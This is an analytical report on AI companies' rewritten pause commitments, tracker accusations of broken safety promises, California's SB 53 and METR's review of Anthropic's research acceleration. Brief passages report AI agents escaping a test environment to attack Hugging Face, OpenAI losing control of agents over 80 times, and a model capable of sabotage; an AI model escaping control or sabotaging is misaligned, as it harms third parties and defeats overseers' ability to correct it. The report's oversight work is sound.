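Companies have revised many of the frameworks that trackers grade. The most important changes concern what a company will do if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. Four of the leading companies had promised, in some form, to stop in that case.

| Company | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training or delay release whenever it cannot meet its own safety procedures | February 2026: delay only if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched |
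| OpenAI | Earlier framework: release only models whose risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower | April 2025: halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until safeguards are specified, but possibly adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Version 1.0: "would" put deployment or development on hold; version 2.0: "may" do so | Versions 3.0 and 3.1: no commitment to a hold |
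| Meta | Framework in force in July 2025: stop development at the "Critical" level and do not release at the "High" level | April 2026: develop with mitigations at "Critical" and deploy with mitigations at "High" |

Anthropic explained its change at the greatest length. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, commits the company to delays in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

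This leaves out the situation that seems most likely, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The Future of Life Institute's summary mentions only the promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead, which makes the new policy look a little weaker than it is. Anthropic later added a softer assurance, writing in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. A tracker could hardly ever show that the company had failed to consider pausing.

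Anthropic kept its existing protections, including those against chemical and biological weapons, but moved a more demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing its models, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public but not binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

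Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem in which, if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic (2026) adds that tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, that governments have acted slowly, and that one company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

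Another argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, explain that crossing one could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Any promise has this weakness if the company making it decides whether it has been triggered. But the new policy has a similar weakness, because Anthropic decides whether it has a significant lead.

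OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, show that the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The Future of Life Institute contrasts this framework with the earlier rule on "medium" risk. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier rule is about releasing models and the later one is about developing them. The clause on competitors is better evidence that the pledge became weaker.

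Google DeepMind weakened its pledge to put development on hold from "would" to "may", then dropped it. In version 2.0, the company had warned that some safeguards are much less valuable unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. The institute's reviewers concluded that the company had effectively voided its pause commitments. That is slightly too strong for deployment, because according to the grading sheets, the company still promises to release a model externally only after an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable.

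Meta made the clearest substitution, replacing "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". The institute calls the old wording the only firm halt in Meta's previous framework and reports no reason from Meta for removing it. In the same revision, Meta added loss of control over AI to the risks it covers and promised a report with each major release, and its overall grade went up. An average of 37 indicators can hide the loss of one important promise. Dropping a demanding promise also makes it easier for a company to say it has "substantially implemented" its framework.

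The reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost", and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They objected most to the shared condition that a company need not apply its rules strictly if competitors do not, and they expect it to cause a race to the bottom. Russell went further on the Future of Life Institute's web page, claiming that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

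Russell's claim is stronger than the policies support, but it has some basis. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out a procedure for going ahead when AI developers as a group are imposing a high level of risk. The company can argue that its own systems add relatively little to that risk. If the decision relies heavily on this argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve it.

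Shortly before the index appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option of a coordinated pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for one. According to the Future of Life Institute, these proposals depend on several companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms. They don't specify what would start or end a pause or who would decide, so trackers can't score them yet.

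### Is a rewritten promise a broken one?

In AGORA's copy, the Seoul text lets signatories change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" as long as they announce the changes and give reasons. Read literally, this includes even the promise in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. Companies would still be committed to managing severe risks effectively, but that is much harder to check.

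Anthropic's defenders argue that it never gave up the right to revise its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the rewrite, makes this point but concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitment was binding. Williams and Freund trace the policy's escape clause through earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

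In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth much. Their case does not depend on the escape clause, because people value a promise to pause for holding even when pausing would hurt the company. If the company can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, employees, customers and governments who relied on it got less than they thought.

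Williams and Freund share some of this concern. They criticise Anthropic for not correcting the belief that its pledge was binding, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker terms without the new reports. They still prefer the rewrite to the alternatives, which were to keep the pledge and fall behind, or to keep it and use the escape clause later. In their view, using the escape clause would have rewarded Anthropic for understating the risks. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

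On this evidence, a tracker should record the promise Anthropic rewrote in February 2026 as "withdrawn", with the date, the old and new terms, and the company's reasons. A company breaks a promise by acting against the terms in force at the time, and nobody had shown that the old policy already required a pause. When Anthropic changed the terms, it wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. Recording the promise as "kept" would be just as misleading as recording it as "broken", because it was never tested. If a company withdraws a promise after the condition for it has been met, the entry should be "broken".

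A state that leaves the Mine Ban Treaty stays bound by it during a notice period. By contrast, Anthropic's only rule on timing is that it must publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, and it announced version 3.0 on that day. A notice period of several months would give employees and outsiders time to object while the old promise still applied. It would also stop a company from dropping a pledge on the day it wanted to release a model.

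### Making changes checkable

The Seoul text gives trackers a test they can apply from outside: whether the company announced the change and gave its reasons. The Future of Life Institute's Seoul indicator does not cover this, though the institute's staff collected much of the evidence needed to do so. California law now similarly requires large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, with a justification.

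Anthropic passes the test, but with a reservation. It promised to record in its changelog how each new version of its policy differed from the last. The entry for version 2.0 describes more than ten changes, but the entry for version 3.0, the largest revision so far, calls it a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. The announcement gives reasons at length but never uses the word "pause". Readers have to compare the old and new policies to find out exactly what the company withdrew.

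That comparison is possible only if the old version is still available. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published versions of their policies as separate files, which allowed the institute's staff to compare the three stages of Google DeepMind's pledge. But Anthropic commits only to keeping the current version of its policy on its website, although it promises to keep its old safety roadmaps there. Wang and colleagues found that some companies take documents down.

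Trackers can guard against rewritten promises by saving each framework on the day it appears and keeping a copy at an independent web archive, so that nobody has to trust the tracker's own file. Software can then mark every sentence that a company added, deleted or changed. A person still has to judge how much each change matters, because changing a single word, such as "would" to "may", can remove most of a commitment. Trackers also need to record when each version applied, so that a checker can compare a model's release with the rules in force that day rather than the current ones.

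Scores also need to be tied to the version graded. The institute's reviewers graded version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, dated 29 April 2026, but in July, the month the index came out, Anthropic was already on version 3.4.

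## Has a tracker ever caught a company breaking its word?

Since 2025, campaigners have several times compared a model's release with its developer's promises and accused the developer of breaking them. The best documented accusations concern Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several OpenAI models. By early December 2026 no court or regulator had publicly upheld any of them, so readers have to judge from the documents. Google did fail for some months to give an explanation it had promised. OpenAI probably departed from the wording of its policy in February 2026, though it disputes this. A later complaint against OpenAI, about missing risk ratings, is weaker than the press coverage suggested.

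### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and presented it as its most capable model. Anyone could use it free of charge, but Google published nothing about the model's safety testing. Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that critics said Google had broken promises it made at the White House and in Seoul.

PauseAI UK, a group campaigning to halt the development of the most powerful AI, based its case on the Seoul text. In its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, British parliamentarians accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". Sixty had signed by August, when Nolan (2025) reported on the letter in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, and the total later reached 63.

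The letter relies mainly on paragraph VIII, which commits companies to explaining how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks. PauseAI's background document, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, also cites paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment and considering outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI claims an explicit breach only of paragraph VIII and accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I. The distinction is sensible because Google said it had tested the model internally before release.

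Most of the evidence is a list of dates:

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the "Experimental" version with no safety report |
| 3 April | Told TechCrunch that it had published no model card because the release was experimental |
| 9 April | Told Fortune about its internal testing, but did not answer whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had taken part |
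| 16 April | Released a "Preview" version with a model card that did not mention outside testing |
| 28 April | Added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card, without naming them |
| August | Told TIME that the institute and other outsiders had tested the model |

Google's excuse for the delay is not very convincing. The parliamentarians argue that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever the company calls the release. By PauseAI's account, the Preview was essentially the same model as the Experimental version, so the change of name hardly explains why only one needed a safety report.

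A better defence for Google is that Paragraph VIII has no deadline and does not clearly require a separate explanation for each model. The White House promise to publish a report on each significant new model fits the complaint more closely, but it has no deadline either, and Google did publish its report after 22 days.

When the letter came out, a spokesperson told TIME that Google DeepMind was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the institute was among the testers of its models, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". This answer helps the campaigners' case because it came five months after the release and gave part of the explanation that paragraph VIII calls for. Google was evidently free to name the institute, so it could probably have done so in April, when reporters asked.

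On this evidence, Google was late with its report and did not comply with paragraph VIII for this model until August at the earliest. The breach concerns disclosure, and nothing in PauseAI's evidence shows that Google skipped a safety test. Campaigners may have chosen Google partly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British politicians could expect an answer from it. The letter asked Google to define deployment, set a timetable for safety reports, and name the outside testers of each model. Google denied the accusation, and the dispute ended unresolved because the Seoul text doesn't appoint anyone to rule on such complaints.

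### GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, turns on a single table. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company lists dangerous capabilities at two levels, High and Critical, with the associated risk in one column and the required safeguards in the next. A model is High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The safeguards column for that level has four entries:

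- security controls;
- safeguards against misuse, for external deployment;
- safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment;
- work on better cyberdefence.

Misalignment here means the model itself acts against its developer's wishes, so the third entry protects OpenAI and the public from a model that OpenAI's own staff are using.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. Within days, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without the misalignment safeguards. The strongest evidence is OpenAI's own *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes a system that monitors internal use of the model only after the fact. OpenAI concedes that this doesn't prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in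 which it sets out how its protections deal with a risk.

OpenAI says the model did not need these safeguards. In a note in the same system card, it calls its framework's wording "ambiguous" and says it meant to require them only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to take many actions in a row without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this.

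The framework offers some support for OpenAI's reading. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column that describes the risk, which is a model that could both act alone for long periods and escape monitoring. If the safeguards address only that danger, requiring them for a model without autonomy would make little sense.

But the condition is missing from the safeguards column, where OpenAI put other conditions, such as "for external deployment". The framework also lists a model's lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should argue a lack of autonomy within the review of safeguards, not use it as a reason to skip the review.

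A reading from before the dispute is useful because nobody yet had a stake in it. In April 2025, the AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised the rule as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for High cyber models in large-scale internal deployment. The summary includes no condition about autonomy, but the word "probably" suggests that the rule's text was not perfectly clear even then.

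Another table in the framework is harder to interpret. In the entry for long-range autonomy, OpenAI promises a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any category. Taken literally, this would apply to every model OpenAI treats as High for biology, and it has been releasing such models since July 2025. If the promise applies only to models that already have long-range autonomy, it supports OpenAI's position.

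One critic, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's account of the case (Gallagher), reports that Steven Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company kept its word only if the model lacks long-range autonomy, and it admits that it has no robust test for this. The evidence in its system card is mixed. The US government's AI testing centre found the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

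Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely engaged in covert deception but was highly capable of sabotage when instructed to attempt it. Apollo warned that such gains in capability may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do, as OpenAI's did. OpenAI also treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy, which it was less able to measure.

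The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, and its case is fairly strong. OpenAI may be sincere about what it meant, but outsiders could rely only on what it had written, and it could have amended the framework before the release. The promise covers "large-scale" internal deployment, and it is uncertain whether this deployment qualified, because OpenAI has not published how widely its staff used the model. OpenAI does mention large-scale monitoring of all internal Codex use.

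The clause mattered because it was meant to prevent the general kind of incident that happened in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident involved different models, and nobody has shown that the disputed safeguards would have stopped the agents.

### The missing risk tiers

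In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI defines three tiers of increasing capability for each risk except manipulation.

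In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had ignored this system. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, released between June and September, do not give a tier for any of the four risks. The Midas Project counts at least three violations of California law in 2026.

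Forlini describes the promise as a commitment to assign every new model a tier in each category. OpenAI's text is looser. The company estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and has no tiers for manipulation. It promises to publish "details" of its assessments in system cards or other reports, but does not expressly promise to publish the tiers. It does commit, without the "where appropriate and practicable" qualification, to reviewing the tiers for each risk before accepting the remaining risk. If OpenAI skipped that review, it broke its word, but a system card without tiers does not prove that OpenAI skipped it, because the company may have assigned tiers in an internal report.

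Readers can also work out some of the missing ratings, so for those risks the complaint is largely about a missing label. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the older Preparedness Framework, whose 2025 version defines that level in almost the same words as the new framework uses for tier 3 for cyberattacks. The High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons likewise match tiers 2 and 3.

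The Midas Project's case is strongest on loss of control. The older framework has no such category, although it does cover AI self-improvement, which overlaps with it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does have a relevant section on alignment, which the company expanded six days after publication to explain the limits of its tests. But readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI places Astra in tier 2, where a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, or in another tier.

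OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It also said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulations. This response doesn't explain why the tiers are missing. The case that OpenAI broke a promise is weaker here than with GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI's qualifications leave it so much discretion. The complaint about transparency is still reasonable, and OpenAI could settle most of it by publishing three numbers with each model.

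### Two claims with thinner evidence

Gallagher describes two other cases, for which the Midas Project is the main source. In one, xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. If Gallagher reports the promise accurately, this is the clearest contradiction of all the cases, because checking it only requires comparing two numbers. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

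The other concerns Google, which promises new risk evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had carried out further safety evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. That is plausible but unproven, and if Google did carry out the further evaluations, it may have kept its promise without publishing the results.

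### California's SB 53

Unlike the other complaints, those about OpenAI are ones a state official could act on. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Nolan's article on GPT-5.3-Codex, the framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and companies may not make misleading statements about their compliance. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

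The companies still choose most of what they promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". This helps a tracker in some ways, because it only has to persuade the attorney general that a company did not do what it had written, not that the framework is too weak or a model is dangerous. The attorney general can then demand the records that the tracker could not see. A penalty under SB 53 would cost the company money and give the tracker's finding official standing, as a UN committee can for a shadow report.

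The law probably also raises the stakes of a company's reply, because misleading statements about compliance are themselves violations. The rule applies when OpenAI tells a reporter that it complies.

But a company can limit its exposure by promising less. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its main policy outside the law's scope. OpenAI now has a similar arrangement. It has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and describes the older Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex might therefore be harder to bring today, because OpenAI could argue that the broken rule was in the voluntary document. The maximum fine, $1 million, is also small for companies of this size. Gallagher compares it with OpenAI's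 valuation of $730 billion.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not publicly acted on either of the Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors often say nothing until they file a case, so this silence isn't evidence that the office rejected the complaint. But nobody with authority has yet decided what OpenAI's framework required.

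OpenAI also made promises directly to the attorney general, in an October 2025 agreement that allowed it to restructure. A year later, campaigners graded its conduct in the *OpenAI Report Card*. One term of the agreement required OpenAI's nonprofit foundation to appoint a director who does not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The campaigners accept that this met the minimum requirement but complain that it missed the intent, because nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. OpenAI kept its word on this term, though the complaint may be a fair criticism of the agreement.

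### The state's separate lawsuit

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over the attack on Hugging Face, not these allegations. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Attorney General Bonta had opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. In its announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office added that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly, but it did not link this monitoring to the Midas Project's complaints.

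The cover of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The suit is not a success for the trackers, but they might be able to use one of its arguments. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it tested its models securely while failing to follow its own internal policies. If a court accepts that argument, a company could face consequences for a false assurance about safety even where SB 53 does not apply. The claims have not yet gone to trial.

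### Comparing documents

All of the trackers' allegations rest on comparing one published document with another, usually a framework with a system card. Anyone can repeat the comparison to check the two Midas Project claims discussed here, one of which is stronger than the other. The method works best when the promise contains a number, like xAI's limit of 50%, or a date. Paragraph VIII of the Seoul text has neither, so Google's five-month delay did not clearly violate a deadline.

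However, the company writes both documents and can remove a contradiction by changing either one. OpenAI plans to resolve the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by rewriting the framework to match what it did. The method also puts candid companies at a disadvantage. The most damaging evidence against OpenAI was its admission that its internal monitoring was not good enough for a Safeguards Report. If OpenAI had left that sentence out, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case, but the model would have been no safer.

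Comparing documents also cannot expose a problem that the company has left out of all of them. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

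## What can outsiders not see, and who has been let in?

How much a tracker can miss depends on the kind of promise it checks. It can check some promises against a public website, but the evidence for others is in access logs, internal messages and the memories of staff.

| Who can observe whether the company complied | A real promise | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | The Seoul signatories would publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit | Finding the document |
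| Anyone able to run a test | xAI would not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on the MASK honesty test | Running the test on the released model |
| Outsiders, if the company discloses enough | The White House signatories would have outside experts red-team their models | Learning who the experts were and what they did |
| Insiders only | The White House signatories would limit access to model weights to staff whose jobs require it | Comparing access logs with people's jobs |

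Outsiders can only partly test even a promise about a released model. A company can change the model or its filters after release, so testers may not be examining the version the company approved. A good result also doesn't show that the company ran the test itself before release.

Disclosure helps trackers verify some promises more than others. If a company names its outside testers, a tracker can ask them what they did, but when a company writes that only authorised staff can open its model weights, the tracker still has only the company's word.

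Outsiders also have difficulty seeing how unreleased models are used. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while two of the company's Mythos models scored 54.8% and 50.3%. Outsiders know this because Anthropic reported it in August 2026, in a document describing the situation as of 15 July.

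A decision to overrule safety staff may leave no trace outside the company. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the risks of new models. Trackers can establish that this power exists, but they would probably learn of its use only from OpenAI or someone who was there.

Trackers mostly take a company's word on promises about test methods, staffing or internal conduct, as the institute admits it does for its index. A company that lied convincingly in a system card could therefore earn a better grade than one that left the subject out.

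### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a tracker checks a promise and reports no breach. How far this should reassure anyone depends on how likely the tracker was to find a breach if there was one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the answer:

P(breach, given a clean report) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the chance of a breach before the check, d is the share of breaches that the tracker detects, and f is the share of kept promises that it wrongly reports as broken. For illustration, take p as 30% and f as 5%. Nobody has measured these figures for AI companies. Out of 1,000 promises, 300 would be broken, and two trackers with different powers of detection would produce these results:

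| | Tracker that detects 80% of breaches | Tracker that detects 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promises it reports | 240 | 30 |
| Broken promises it misses | 60 | 270 |
| Kept promises it wrongly reports as broken | 35 | 35 |
| Kept promises it clears | 665 | 665 |
| Chance of a breach after a clean report | 60 ÷ 725 = 8% | 270 ÷ 935 = 29% |
| Chance of a breach after an accusation | 240 ÷ 275 = 87% | 30 ÷ 65 = 46% |

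A clean report from the first tracker lowers the estimated chance of a breach from 30% to about 8%. Even an identically worded report from the second would barely change the estimate, because that tracker had little chance of finding a breach if there was one.

The second tracker's accusations are more informative than its silence, since an accusation raises the chance of a breach from 30% to 46%. A breach is still less likely than not, because when a tracker finds few real breaches, a high proportion of its accusations are false alarms.

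Repeating a weak check helps less than one might expect. If ten trackers of the second kind checked the same promise independently and all found nothing, the chance of a breach would still be about 20%. In practice, they would read many of the same documents and miss many of the same things, so the chance would be higher.

A tracker can detect some broken promises much more reliably than others. It will almost certainly notice if a company fails to publish a safety framework. But most White House signatories disclosed nothing about the security of their model weights that earned a point, so the chance that a tracker would notice a failure there may be below 10%.

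### Asking companies and their staff

The simplest way to learn about a company's internal conduct is to send it questions. The survey for the July 2026 index had 34 questions: 16 on whistleblowing policies, nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams, six on outside testing before release, and three on internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute received answers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

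Those five companies also took the top five places in the index. This may be because more careful companies are more willing to answer, but the institute also gives credit for taking part. Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, so that credit may have decided fifth place. The answers can reveal practices that a company has never published, but they are still self-reported.

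Employees can contradict that account. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Outsiders could not have learned how long the safety tests took by testing GPT-4o themselves or reading OpenAI's website.

California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. Developers may not retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. The act requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a covered employee who reports that the company ignored its framework is reporting a violation.

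SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. An employee who takes the same evidence to a tracker or a newspaper would have to rely on other laws. Reporting a broken promise that isn't in the company's SB 53 framework, such as one made at the White House, is protected only if the breach creates the kind of danger the act describes.

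A good whistleblowing policy is not enough if staff are afraid to use it. The Future of Life Institute gives Meta's policy reasonable marks for quality but finds that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company.

Trackers also have to decide what to do with a whistleblower's evidence. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and news reports. Including employees' accounts would make a tracker more likely to detect a breach, but probably also more likely to raise false alarms, since a former employee may hold a grudge or have seen only part of what happened. A tracker that publishes an internal document to prove its case may reveal who supplied it.

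### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company can also invite outsiders in. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because Anthropic's framework ties its promises about delay to models that could compress about two years of recent AI progress into one.

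Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work and interviewed about 15 staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR describing the access as "unprecedented". Anthropic supplied measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models, computing power figures, and forecasts for a future model.

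Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR also did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It could therefore check whether Anthropic's figures were consistent with one another and with what staff said, but it had less opportunity to produce its own figures.

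Anthropic also narrowed the assessment while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached a conclusion. This was probably the subject in the assessment closest to the Seoul promise to assign enough resources to managing risk, and no outsider can check it without the company's help.

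METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Its main public evidence is an index of the models' scores on many benchmarks, which has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

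Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could have concluded that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a single jump. That conclusion is much harder to believe when the internal models are included. METR could place the internal models on the same timeline because Anthropic told it when each one became available to most employees.

### Checking the August risk report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on its models' risks, as it promised in its framework. In the August 2026 report, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and the company thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a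 factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The public sentence may have been true, but it left out most of Anthropic's doubt about a point that matters under the company's own framework. A tracker comparing public documents could not have discovered the omission.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's framework, went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. These judgements concern how Anthropic applied its own threshold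 and do not show that it broke a promise.

In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI, which METR thought was weak evidence because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Much of the other evidence was not public. METR had seen some of it through other projects but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

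### Who controlled what METR published

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions in the November assessment, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help rival developers move faster.

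METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a company gets from the same computing power) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Criticism of the public benchmark figures may therefore not apply to METR's main reasons.

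Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment but gave it free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. METR used most of them to analyse the data. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and asked a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

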